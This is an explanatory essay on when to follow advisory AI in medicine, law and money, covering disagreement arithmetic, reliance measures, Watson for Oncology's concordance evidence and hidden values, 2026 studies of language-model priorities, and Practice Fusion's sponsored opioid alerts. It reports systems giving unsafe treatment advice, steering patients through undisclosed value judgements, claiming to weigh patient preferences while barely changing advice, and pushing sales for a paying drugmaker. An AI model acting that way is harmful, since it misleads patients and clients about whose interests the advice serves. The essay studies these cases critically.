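# Trust, disclosure and shared decisions in AI systems that advise on medicine, law and money

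## What an advisory AI system is, and when following it is rational

An advisory AI system is software that makes recommendations or predictions but leaves the decision to a person. In a clinic, a program rates a mole as probably malignant and a dermatologist decides whether to remove it. In a courtroom, a judge sees a score estimating the defendant's chance of being arrested again, then passes sentence. An investment program proposes a portfolio and the saver decides whether to accept it. Clinicians use the term "clinical decision support" for advisory software that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, now give similar advice to anyone who types a question, often with no professional involved.

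Whether an AI system gives advice or makes decisions depends on the rules and working conditions around it. A risk score is advice if the judge may set it aside, but it becomes a decision if a rule requires detention for every score above a threshold. Many real arrangements fall in between. For example, a clinician who has ten seconds per alert and no way to check any of them has formal authority over the decision but little practical control. A common reason for keeping a person involved, given in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), is that the law can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm.

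Several parties influence or bear the result. A developer builds the system, chooses the data and decides what the system should predict or favour. An institution (a hospital, a court, a brokerage) buys it and decides which cases it is used for. A professional receives the output and is responsible for what follows. The patient, client or defendant bears the outcome, and often knows least about how accurate the system is and who profits from its advice. When a member of the public consults a chatbot directly, no professional is involved, and the same person makes the decision and bears the result.

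Advice that matches what the person already thought leaves the decision where it was, though it may raise confidence. The hard case is disagreement.

### The rule for disagreement

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) proposes a rule for responding to an adviser who disagrees with you. When you learn of the disagreement, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been in advance, given a disagreement in these circumstances. "In advance" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. So a person who wants the right answer should follow the adviser if, given that they disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right. Elga had human advisers in mind, but the rule depends only on their accuracy.

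Elga argues against giving your own view extra weight just because it is yours. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, each call the winner of a series of horse races, and you never see the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever you differed, then after a hundred differences you would have strong "evidence" that you are the better judge, all of it from your own opinions. A radiologist who counts every disagreement with the software as the software's error builds up the same kind of record. Only outcomes, such as biopsies or later scans, can show who was wrong. Thomas Kelly, one of the philosophers Elga answers, holds that whoever has in fact read the evidence correctly may stand firm. He may be right, but this is little help to the radiologist, because a correct reading and a mistaken one can feel the same.

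Take a yes/no question, and suppose that the errors of person and system are independent. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy and $a$ the system's. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+h(1-a)}$$

A doctor who is right 70% of the time and a system that is right 85% of the time disagree in 36% of cases. Only the system is right in 25.5% of all cases (0.85 × 0.30), and only the doctor is right in 10.5% (0.70 × 0.15). The system is therefore right in about 71% of the disagreements, so the doctor should defer to it.

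Suppose instead that the system is only 60% accurate for patients like this one, perhaps because its training data included few of them, while the doctor is still 70% accurate. Only the system is then right in 18% of cases, and only the doctor in 28%. The system is therefore right in about 39% of disagreements, and the doctor should keep to their own judgment. This weakness may not be apparent from the system's overall accuracy. If such patients make up a tenth of the total and the system is 88% accurate for everybody else, its overall accuracy is still about 85%. Disclosing how often and for whom a system is right or wrong, known as performance disclosure, can therefore reverse the rational choice.

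The relevant accuracy can also depend on which answer the system gave. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-known mammography example. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, a test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women is right about 90% of the time overall, but its positive results are right only about 7% of the time.

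Elga's clause about circumstances covers more than statistics of this sort. If you know that your friend thinks badly in the heat, then on a hot day you should go by her accuracy on hot days rather than her average. The clause also covers missing information. A forecaster who doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds will put the chance of rain too low, so you should ask what she would think if she knew. A doctor is in the same position as you when she has just heard about a symptom that nobody entered into the system. An answer that looks absurd also counts as a circumstance. If two friends split a modest dinner bill and one arrives at ten times the other's figure, the one with the ordinary figure can reasonably favour it.

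Assuming that doctor and system err independently is convenient but often wrong. Both may have learned from the same flawed labels, or the same blurred image may mislead both. With two possible answers, correlated errors do not change whom to follow, because the share of cases in which only the system is right, minus the share in which only the doctor is right, always equals $a - h$. Correlation does change how often they disagree and how likely an answer they agree on is to be right. Suppose they are wrong together in 10% of cases instead of the 4.5% that independence implies. They then disagree in 25% of cases, and the system is right in 80% of those. But an answer they agree on is right 87% of the time, compared with 93% under independence, so the system's agreement should reassure the doctor less.

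When one error is worse than the other, the best action may not match the more likely answer. Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion is malignant and the system rates it benign. Half of such lesions are malignant, and the doctor and the system are each as accurate on malignant lesions as on benign ones. On the original figures, the system has a 71% chance of being right, so the chance of cancer is 29%. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worth doing whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. The doctor should then believe the system but still do the biopsy. If missing a cancer is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33% and the biopsy is no longer worth doing. Accuracy figures can't determine how much worse a missed cancer is, and the patient has the best claim to decide that.

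### Telling good advice from bad

Under the rule, a user either accepts or ignores all the advice on a given kind of case. Professionals seldom work like that, and instead use their discretion on each piece of advice. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed how this can go wrong, with the expert systems of the 1980s in mind. Their imagined user is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half of the advice, with no ability to pick the good half, and after rejecting advice has less time left and solves the problem only 40% of the time. The pair scores 55%, worse than either alone. Even if rejecting advice took no time, the pair would score 65%, the average of the two, because the user can't tell which advice is good.

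Some ability to judge when to follow the advice helps. A user who accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad reaches 66% accuracy, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the advice. A user who can predict with 70% accuracy whether they would solve the problem unaided, and who uses the aid only when they expect to fail, reaches 74%.

Researchers now measure this ability with two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full. A person records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their answer,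 out of those where their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The table shows 200 invented yes/no cases for the doctor and the system above, with accuracies of 70% and 85% and independent errors.

| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 119 | 119 | none |
| Wrong | Right | 51 | 17 | RAIR = 17/51 = 33% |
| Right | Wrong | 21 | 17 | RSR = 17/21 = 81% |
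| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 0 | none |

The 128 cases of initial agreement count towards neither ratio because, as von Felten and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or kept to their own judgment. In 34 cases the doctor starts with a wrong answer and rejects correct advice, which is under-reliance. In 4 cases the doctor gives up a correct answer for wrong advice, which is over-reliance. The doctor finishes with 153 correct answers, or 76.5%, which is more than the doctor would get alone but well below the system's score.

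Real people behave much like this doctor. Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and rearrest. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, made up of 21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Based on these rounded averages, people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI.

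A person who always followed the advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Each time they gave up a right answer for a wrong one would be a mistake in hindsight. But if they cannot tell right advice from wrong, and know that the system is more likely to be right than they are, they have no better policy when the stakes are equal. Whether reliance is rational depends on the evidence a person has at the time, while RAIR and RSR compare the final answer with the truth.

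Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, should produce a low RSR. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even where it is more accurate than the alternative, should produce a low RAIR. But a low ratio doesn't prove that either tendency caused it. The people in the pooled data mostly stuck to their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, and attachment to their own opinions would also produce that pattern. There is also less evidence on professionals than the volume of research suggests. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers.

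If people discriminate so poorly, one response is to stop asking them to do it. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides the cases where they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The researchers calculated this from recorded judgments rather than from a working clinic, and the second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

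### A track record or a reason

All of this assumes the person has some estimate of the system's accuracy. Elga offers no method for rating an adviser and considers the question huge and specific to each field. It is especially hard to answer for software whose workings nobody can follow.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend relying on an algorithm's track record, a position they call computational reliabilism. They argue that no human can survey the steps by which a complex learned algorithm classifies a mole, but a doctor can still be justified in believing the result if the process behind it is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm, through validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the record of successes and failures. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*,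 calls this general position the Validation View and associates it with the philosopher Alex John London, among others. Its defenders point to drugs that doctors prescribe because trials have shown they work, although nobody knows how.

Holm objects that validation is not enough when a patient has to choose. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this option should turn out better than the others. This is a strong objection to relying on accuracy figures alone, but less clearly an argument for explaining the algorithm. The woman needs to know what the ranking counts as a good result and how the alternatives compare by that measure, and good validation data could include both. Durán and Jongsma themselves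 accept that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result.

Holm defends what he calls the Explanation View, on which the clinician must have an account of why the system produced its output. This might be a heat map of the regions of a scan that weighed most. The view is attractive because a doctor who learned that an output depended on a smudge on the lens would know to discount it. Durán and Jongsma object that this only moves the opacity, because the explanation comes from another algorithm that the doctor understands no better than the first. Critics whom Holm discusses add that a heat map shows where the important region is but not what about it mattered, and that clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they themselves find significant.

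He replies that simplified models can explain. The ideal gas law is false of every real gas and still helps people understand gases. But physicists have checked where that law holds and where it breaks down, and an explanation method would need the same kind of checking, so the case for reasons also depends on a track record.

### Relying and trusting

Philosophers dispute whether people can trust such software. Hatherley argued in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020) that they can only rely on it. A thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to leave next Monday but doesn't trust her, whereas a patient who goes back to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years does trust his doctor. The philosophers Hatherley draws on explain the difference by motive. Russell Hardin holds that trust includes a belief that the other person takes your interests into account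 because they are yours, and Annette Baier describes it as reliance on goodwill. Software has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it, so trusting it would be like trusting the sun to rise. Hatherley worries that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients may lose part of a relationship that rests on obligation and care.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, replied that trust can take a simpler form, in which a doctor who has seen enough of a system's performance relies on it without checking it each time. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objected that the question matters little because people mostly care about reliability.

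Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, gives a fuller definition of trust, in which trusting a system means granting it discretion over a question because of what one expects it to do and what it is for. Suppose a hospital adopts a colour-coded risk score, and a doctor lets it largely settle which frail patients receive an intervention. The people who built the score and invited her to use it then owe her a score that is fit for that purpose, even though she may direct her trust at the software.

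One can also leave the definition open and start from the ways trust fails. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or trust a deserving one for a bad reason, such as convenience. Distrust can also be unjustified, as when a patient rejects a well-tested system out of prejudice against its maker. But a patient may rightly doubt a system because its developers trained it only on data from other populations. Even when trusting for a bad reason turns out well, the same habit can lead the person to trust the wrong system later.

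Mainz seems right about the choice of whether to follow one piece of advice, because the disagreement rule requires accuracy and not goodwill. Feelings of trust are also a poor guide to that choice, and Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings do not reveal whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Motive still matters, because developers and institutions have motives even if software has none. A company that sells a drug, for example, has an interest in how often a program recommends it.

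### What disclosure can supply

A patient or client may learn four things about an advisory system. The first is notice of use, which is disclosure that an AI system took part in a decision or message. It gives no reason to accept or reject the advice, but without it the patient does not know there is anything to ask about. The second is performance disclosure, which supplies the accuracy figures used in the disagreement rule. The third is an explanation, meaning the reasons, evidence or image regions offered to support one output. It can alert the person to something unusual about the case, but it can also mislead. The fourth is disclosure of values and interests, which covers what the makers built the system to favour and who gains from its advice. This matters because the disagreement rule assumes a shared standard of what is "right". A system may be 85% accurate about which treatment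 gives the longest survival and still be a poor guide for a patient who cares more about staying out of hospital.

In shared decision-making, a professional and a patient or client weigh the evidence together and choose according to the patient's or client's aims. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, for whom one treatment would rule out an activity she considers very important to her quality of life. No prediction, however accurate, can establish how much that loss should count, so the AI's output cannot by itself settle what to do. The professional deliberates with Hannah rather than just giving her the facts and leaving her to decide alone.

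Informed consent requires less. It is agreement that a person gives after hearing the material information, meaning what a reasonable person in that position would consider significant for the decision. A patient can consent to a single proposal without comparing alternatives. If a system is advertised as 85% accurate but is only 60% accurate for patients like the one deciding, the lower figure is surely material. It is less obvious that the mere fact that the system was used is material.

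Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice, or withholding information, for that person's own good. A doctor who hides a system's dissenting answer to spare a patient worry acts paternalistically, but a brokerage that hides a conflict of interest does not, because it acts for its own benefit. A ranked list of treatments can also steer a patient, because any ranking reflects values. The clinician who passes the list on may not know whose idea of the patient's good determined the order.

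## Watson for Oncology: treatment rankings built on fixed values

The Watson for Oncology program ranked treatments for a cancer patient and left the choice to the patient and their doctors. IBM built it with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a cancer hospital in New York. They announced the project in March 2012, as Horowitz (2012) reported in *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research*. Hospitals on five continents later signed up for it, and ethicists used it as an example when arguing about whose values a treatment ranking contains.

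### What the program took in and what it displayed

*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) quotes the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall's description of Watson for Oncology. The program took the patient's age, sex, type and stage of cancer, family history, test results and other illnesses from the medical record. The doctor checked these details and added anything missing. The program then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). For each treatment, the doctor could open one set of articles that Sloan Kettering doctors had picked to support it and another that the program had found. The program also listed side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, and hospitals could adapt it to local guidelines and available drugs.

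In 2017, the medical news site STAT reported that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors had taught Watson for Oncology how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The program's recommendations came from this training, and its literature search supplied background reading. IBM's advertising had suggested that the program detected patterns in the medical literature that people might have missed. STAT's report also ran in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

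STAT's reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what to recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision. The doctors made their choices anyway. Later sessions would add real patients' records, but the program learned from them which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not which patients lived longest.

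McDougall, by contrast, wrote that the program ranked options by statistics on "disease-free survival", meaning survival without the cancer coming back. The doctors' preferences may have decided the colour and survival figures the order within each colour, but neither account includes this explanation. In both accounts, someone other than the patient had decided in advance what made one treatment better than another.

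Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. The Cancer Letter's *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology* (2016) reported the first Chinese deal, and by the time of STAT's investigation more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use the program. Only two of the hospitals that had adopted it were in the United States. At one of them, Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient data. When STAT's reporters visited, the program was used for a 73-year-old with lung cancer and recommended a chemotherapy regimen the oncologists had already chosen.

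### Agreement as evidence

IBM's main evidence for the program was "concordance", the share of cases in which its advice matched that of a hospital's tumour board, the specialists who discuss each cancer case. An Indian study found concordance of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer, and a Thai study found 83% overall. IBM had run no clinical trial to test whether patients did better when their doctors used the program.

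Evaluators had a reason to settle for measuring agreement with doctors. A later biopsy can show whether software diagnosed a tumour correctly, but when software recommends a treatment, the patient receives only one, and nobody sees what would have happened with another. Randomised trials help, but often no trial has covered patients similar enough to the one being treated, so expert opinion is the nearest thing to a standard. Di Nucci and colleagues add that agreement can be good enough evidence for a hospital that only wants to save its doctors time, since the program then needs to be only about as good as they are. Agreement can't show that the program is better than the doctors, because a better program would sometimes disagree with them.

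The published figures were also generous, since the two studies counted a match if the board's choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber group. IBM funded the Indian study, and IBM employees co-wrote the Thai one. A later Indian paper on breast cancer reported 93% agreement. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) discusses a critique that this paper left out many patients and let the oncologists change their choices before a second calculation.

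Agreement was much lower elsewhere. Several South Korean studies found about 40%. Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tested the program on 31 virtual patients. About a third of its recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. One Danish doctor complained that the program gave weight to American studies that European doctors would discard. The hospital decided not to buy the program.

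Tupasela and Di Nucci explain that comparing a program's recommendation with a board's does little to show whether either is right. If the two agree, both may have found the best treatment or both may have missed it, and a shared mistake gives everyone false confidence. Either may be wrong if they disagree.

The rate at which the program agrees with the board limits how much their accuracy can differ, but it doesn't show that either is good at choosing treatments. Suppose each case has two possible treatments, one of which is better, and the program agrees with the board in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, exactly one of them picks the better treatment, so their accuracy can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the board picks the better treatment 60% of the time, the program does so between 50% and 70% of the time.

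Because the program was trained by Sloan Kettering's doctors, its agreement with a board in Bangkok or Copenhagen mostly measured how closely that board's practice resembled theirs. A board may also have given little thought to what a particular patient wanted. If it always recommends the treatment with the longest survival, a program that always agrees with it will give bad advice to a patient who would prefer a shorter, more comfortable life.

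In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents showed the program had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments. The Japan Times (2018) noted that no harm to patients had been reported, and Pharma Manufacturing's *IBM pulling the plug on Watson AI sales for drug discovery* (2019) said the errors had come up in internal tests on fake patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell data and products from its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The buyer completed the purchase that summer and renamed the business Merative (Imaging Technology News, 2022). One consultant told TechTarget that the business could not recover from the setbacks caused by early missteps, especially in cancer care.

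### McDougall's argument

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) raises an objection that would apply even if better training eliminated unsafe advice and made every prediction accurate. Any ranking of treatments needs a measure of a good result, and Watson for Oncology used disease-free survival. Patients differ in how much they value survival compared with avoiding pain, staying independent or spending time at home. The program's ranking may therefore differ from a given patient's, and its display does not show that a different aim would produce a different list. McDougall argues that if the value judgements in such systems are fixed and hidden, medicine risks moving back towards paternalism.

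Suppose treatment A keeps 70% of patients free of cancer for five years but leaves 30% with permanent nerve damage, while treatment B keeps 64% free of cancer and leaves 5% with nerve damage. A ranking by disease-free survival puts A first for everyone. But a pianist might think nerve damage would be half as bad as a recurrence of the cancer. Counting a recurrence as 1 unit of harm, her expected harm is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45 under A and 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.385 under B, so B is better for her. For someone who thinks nerve damage is only a tenth as bad as a recurrence, the expected harm is 0.33 under A and 0.365 under B, so A is better. B becomes the better choice once a patient considers nerve damage more than about a quarter as bad as a recurrence.

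McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals. In the example, the program would ask how bad nerve damage would be for the patient and rank the treatments accordingly. She thinks such a system could do more for shared decision-making than no system, because it would make doctor and patient discuss the patient's aims explicitly.

"Covert" is a little strong for Watson, because a doctor could see the survival figures and side effects and work out that a patient who feared nerve damage might want the second-ranked treatment. But the side effects did not change the ranking, and the patient would normally hear about the list from the doctor.

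The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused advice with decision-making. He argued that the program only supplied evidence-based advice, which the doctor and patient could still weigh against what the patient wanted. He also thought that machine learning on large amounts of data could make treatment more personal. McDougall (2019) answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that Di Nucci had mistaken her view for a technological doom story, when she had claimed that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

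Advice can steer people even if, as Di Nucci rightly says, a ranking doesn't bind anyone, and a doctor can correct for a value judgement only if she notices it. In a later chapter, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela concede much of this. They observe that doctors and patients had always disputed how much disease-free survival should count, and that IBM's choice made this measure the default. They also worry that developers will favour such measures because they are easy to quantify.

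Whether a ranking steers patients is partly an empirical question. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes propose to answer it by measuring value-congruence, or whether a patient's choice matches what the patient cares about. Researchers already use this measure for patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help patients compare options. Researchers could ask patients how much they care about survival and about side effects, let some of them decide with the ranking and some without, and compare how often each group picks the option that fits its answers. If the group with the ranking does worse, Di Nucci's distinction has not protected those patients.

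The measure would be hard to apply because many patients have no settled view about nerve damage before a doctor raises it. If they form that view while looking at a list with one treatment in green, their stated values may fit their choice because the list influenced both. A study would have to ask about values first, or show some patients the treatments in no particular order.

### The same problem in a yes/no alert

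A program can contain a value judgement without ranking anything. Jonathan Birch and colleagues made this point in 2022 about systems that only report whether a patient needs attention. Such a program estimates a risk, compares it with a threshold that somebody chose, and shows an alert if the risk is higher. As in the earlier biopsy example, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the patient.

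Let $p$ be the risk that the patient has the disease, $N$ the harm of needless treatment and $M$ the harm of missed treatment. Treating everyone with this risk causes an average harm of $(1-p)N$, because a share $1-p$ of them are healthy. Treating none of them causes an average harm of $pM$. Treatment is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{N}{N+M}$$

Two patients each have a 15% risk of a disease. The first thinks missing the disease would be nine times as bad as needless treatment, so her threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 9) = 10% and she should have it. The second thinks missing it would be three times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 25% and he should decline.

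No single alert threshold suits both patients. If the program alerts at 10%, the second patient gets a warning he should not act on, given his own aims. If it alerts at 25%, neither patient gets a warning, which is worse because the first patient's doctor sees nothing to question. Better prediction wouldn't help, since the 15% estimate may be right for both.

The obvious fix is to show the risk alongside or instead of the alert, so that doctor and patient can apply the patient's own threshold. The percentages must be calibrated, meaning that about 15 of every 100 patients given a 15% risk have the disease. The doctor also has to know how well the treatment works, because $M$ should include only the harm that treatment would prevent. If treatment prevents half of the harm, the first patient's ratio falls from 9 to 4.5 and her threshold rises to about 18%, so she should decline too. Few patients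 could state such a ratio unprompted, but a doctor can estimate it by asking how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to avoid one missed case. In an emergency there may be no time to ask, so the hospital needs a default threshold that someone has chosen openly and can defend.

### "Why this treatment?"

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, whose breast cancer example Holm uses, think showing the numbers would not be enough. They argue that if an opaque system predicts better than doctors, doctors ought to rely on it. Doctors who do so can't say why it recommends a treatment, and a patient needs to know why before she can relate the treatment to her own values. On this argument, shared decision-making becomes harder as opaque systems improve.

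Many "why" questions can be answered without explaining the algorithm. From good validation data, the patient can learn how the treatments compare, what side effects each would have, and whether the figures hold for women of her age with her type of tumour.

One question does require information from inside the system: which facts about the patient affected the estimate. This matters when a fact is wrong or out of date, because the patient may be the only person in the room who knows. So Bjerring and Busch have identified a real problem with opacity, but a smaller one than their conclusion suggests.

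The case for giving doctors reasons is stronger when the system has no track record. Durán and Jongsma's defence of opaque systems depends on showing that the system is reliable, and Watson for Oncology had only its concordance figures as evidence. Di Nucci and colleagues conclude that without an independent standard for the best treatment, doctors can check the advice only by looking at the reasons for it, so they need reasons they themselves recognise as good.

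Watson recommended a treatment for the simple reason that doctors at one New York hospital preferred it for similar patients. Users did not always know this. The head of thoracic oncology at Jupiter Medical Center told STAT, in a story carried by Scientific American, that he described the program to patients as "a worldwide consultation". IBM also did not reveal how the program weighted different studies. Tupasela and Di Nucci found no public history of its versions, so two hospitals that published results on "Watson" may have tested different versions of the program. IBM could have disclosed all this without having to work out how machines reason.

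Di Nucci and colleagues think "It was Watson's first choice" is possibly a worse answer for a doctor to give a patient than "It's my first choice". Neither gives a reason, but the second at least comes from someone in the room whom the patient can challenge.

### Tools built for shared decisions

McDougall hoped for systems that would help patients make decisions based on their own aims. Little research has yet tested whether AI systems do this. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for *AI and shared decision-making* and found 927 separate records. Their results cover 78 studies, although their abstract gives the number as 66. Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies, mostly of what doctors and patients think about AI, and 18 were reviews. Only six were experiments, and another six were plans for experiments with no results yet. Nearly half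 of the studies did not specify what kind of AI they were discussing.

The reviewers excluded 70 studies of AI that predicts risks or outcomes and 30 on patient education, because these contained too little about how the software affected shared decisions. Researchers have therefore done plenty of work on producing numbers for patients but very little on whether those numbers help patients choose. The reviewers list failures of communication, neglect of patients' preferences and the absence of patients and clinicians from the design of the tools among the main risks. They are hopeful that AI can clarify options and fit recommendations to individual values, but the review includes only six experiments, so there is still little experimental evidence for this.

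In one of the included studies, people who had had colorectal surgery gave their views on software that would advise surgeons during an operation. They saw it as an adviser rather than a leader, and wanted the surgeon to be free to reject its advice.

### The values of language models

A general-purpose language model has to favour one option when a doctor or patient asks it for a recommendation, even though no oncologists have colour-coded the treatments for it. Two studies from 2026 measured what such models tend to favour.

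*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) collected recommendations from 12 models and 25 American physicians on 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. An LLM drafted the cases, and physicians edited them and rejected the poor ones. The researchers marked whether each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or is neutral (0) towards four values that medical ethicists commonly use: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They asked each model for a recommendation ten times per case, and each physician once per case.

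They then estimated how much each value counted. For case $i$, let $\Delta_{i,v}$ be the first option's mark on value $v$ minus the second option's. The model of choice is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the first option and $w_v$ is the weight given to value $v$. Somebody who keeps choosing the option that is better for autonomy, even at a cost to the other values, gets a high $w$ for autonomy. The researchers rescaled the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

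In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. Their written answers usually mentioned values on both sides, then made the same recommendation as before.

Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled priorities than most individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6.1% to 12.8% of the weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians. Medicine has no agreed weighting, so this difference doesn't make those models wrong. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, and will usually get the same answer by asking the same model again.

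The exact percentages are uncertain. When other physicians marked the options again, they agreed with each other only 59% of the time, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value under the new marks. GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were furthest from the physicians with either set of marks. The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the research. The panel also contained no patients as such, so a model's closeness to it is little evidence of closeness to the person who will have the treatment. Watson's agreement with a tumour board had a similar limitation.

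A model with strong defaults would do less harm if it changed its advice when patients said what they wanted. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026), a small pilot, tested whether four models did this, using one case description from cancer care and one from cardiology. Basu added a statement such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and recorded how aggressive the recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

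Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time. The average change in the recommendation was between 0.13 and 0.27 of the largest possible change, or about half a point to one point on the scale. When the patient's statement implied a clear direction, DeepSeek-R1's recommendation always moved that way, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so in 62.5% of cases. A doctor who reads that the model has "considered" the patient's preferences therefore learns little about whether they affected the advice.

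It is harder to say how far the recommendations should have moved, because a small change is correct if one treatment is much better on nearly any view, and Basu had no independent judgement of the right answer. The models also rated how aggressive their own advice was, and he ran each combination only once. In a further test on GPT-5.2, he made the model list the patient's values before reasoning, and the recommendations moved slightly less than before. Making it score each treatment against several criteria, or state its own default leaning, helped a little, but not by a statistically significant amount.

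Basu offers his figures as a first attempt to fill in "Values In the Model" labels, which a symposium on AI in healthcare had proposed, modeled on nutrition labels. Such a label would disclose a system's values before a doctor relied on it. It might need a separate entry for each field of medicine, because GPT-5.2 scored 4 on the cardiology case and 3 on the cancer case. But each field had only one patient, so the difference may come from the patients rather than the fields.

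## Opioid prompts and a robo-adviser's cash: advice with undisclosed interests

Watson for Oncology's rankings reflected what its trainers thought was good treatment. A system can also favour an option because its maker earns money when the user chooses it. Two American companies settled cases about such advice: Practice Fusion with the Department of Justice in January 2020, and Schwab with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, in June 2022. Neither company needed machine learning, since Practice Fusion wrote a few fixed rules for when a message about pain would appear on a doctor's screen, and Schwab chose how much of a client's portfolio to hold in cash.

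### Practice Fusion's pain alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave independent doctors free software for keeping patients' records. The company said roughly 30,000 practices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Part of its income came from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts about what doctors should consider or test for in the patient they were seeing.

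In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted that it had designed one set of alerts to increase sales of extended-release opioids, painkillers that act over many hours. These drugs are highly addictive and more dangerous than immediate-release opioids. They were also more profitable for Pharma Co. X, the statement's name for the company that paid for the alerts. A separate Department of Justice document describes Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paying Practice Fusion kickbacks for this purpose.

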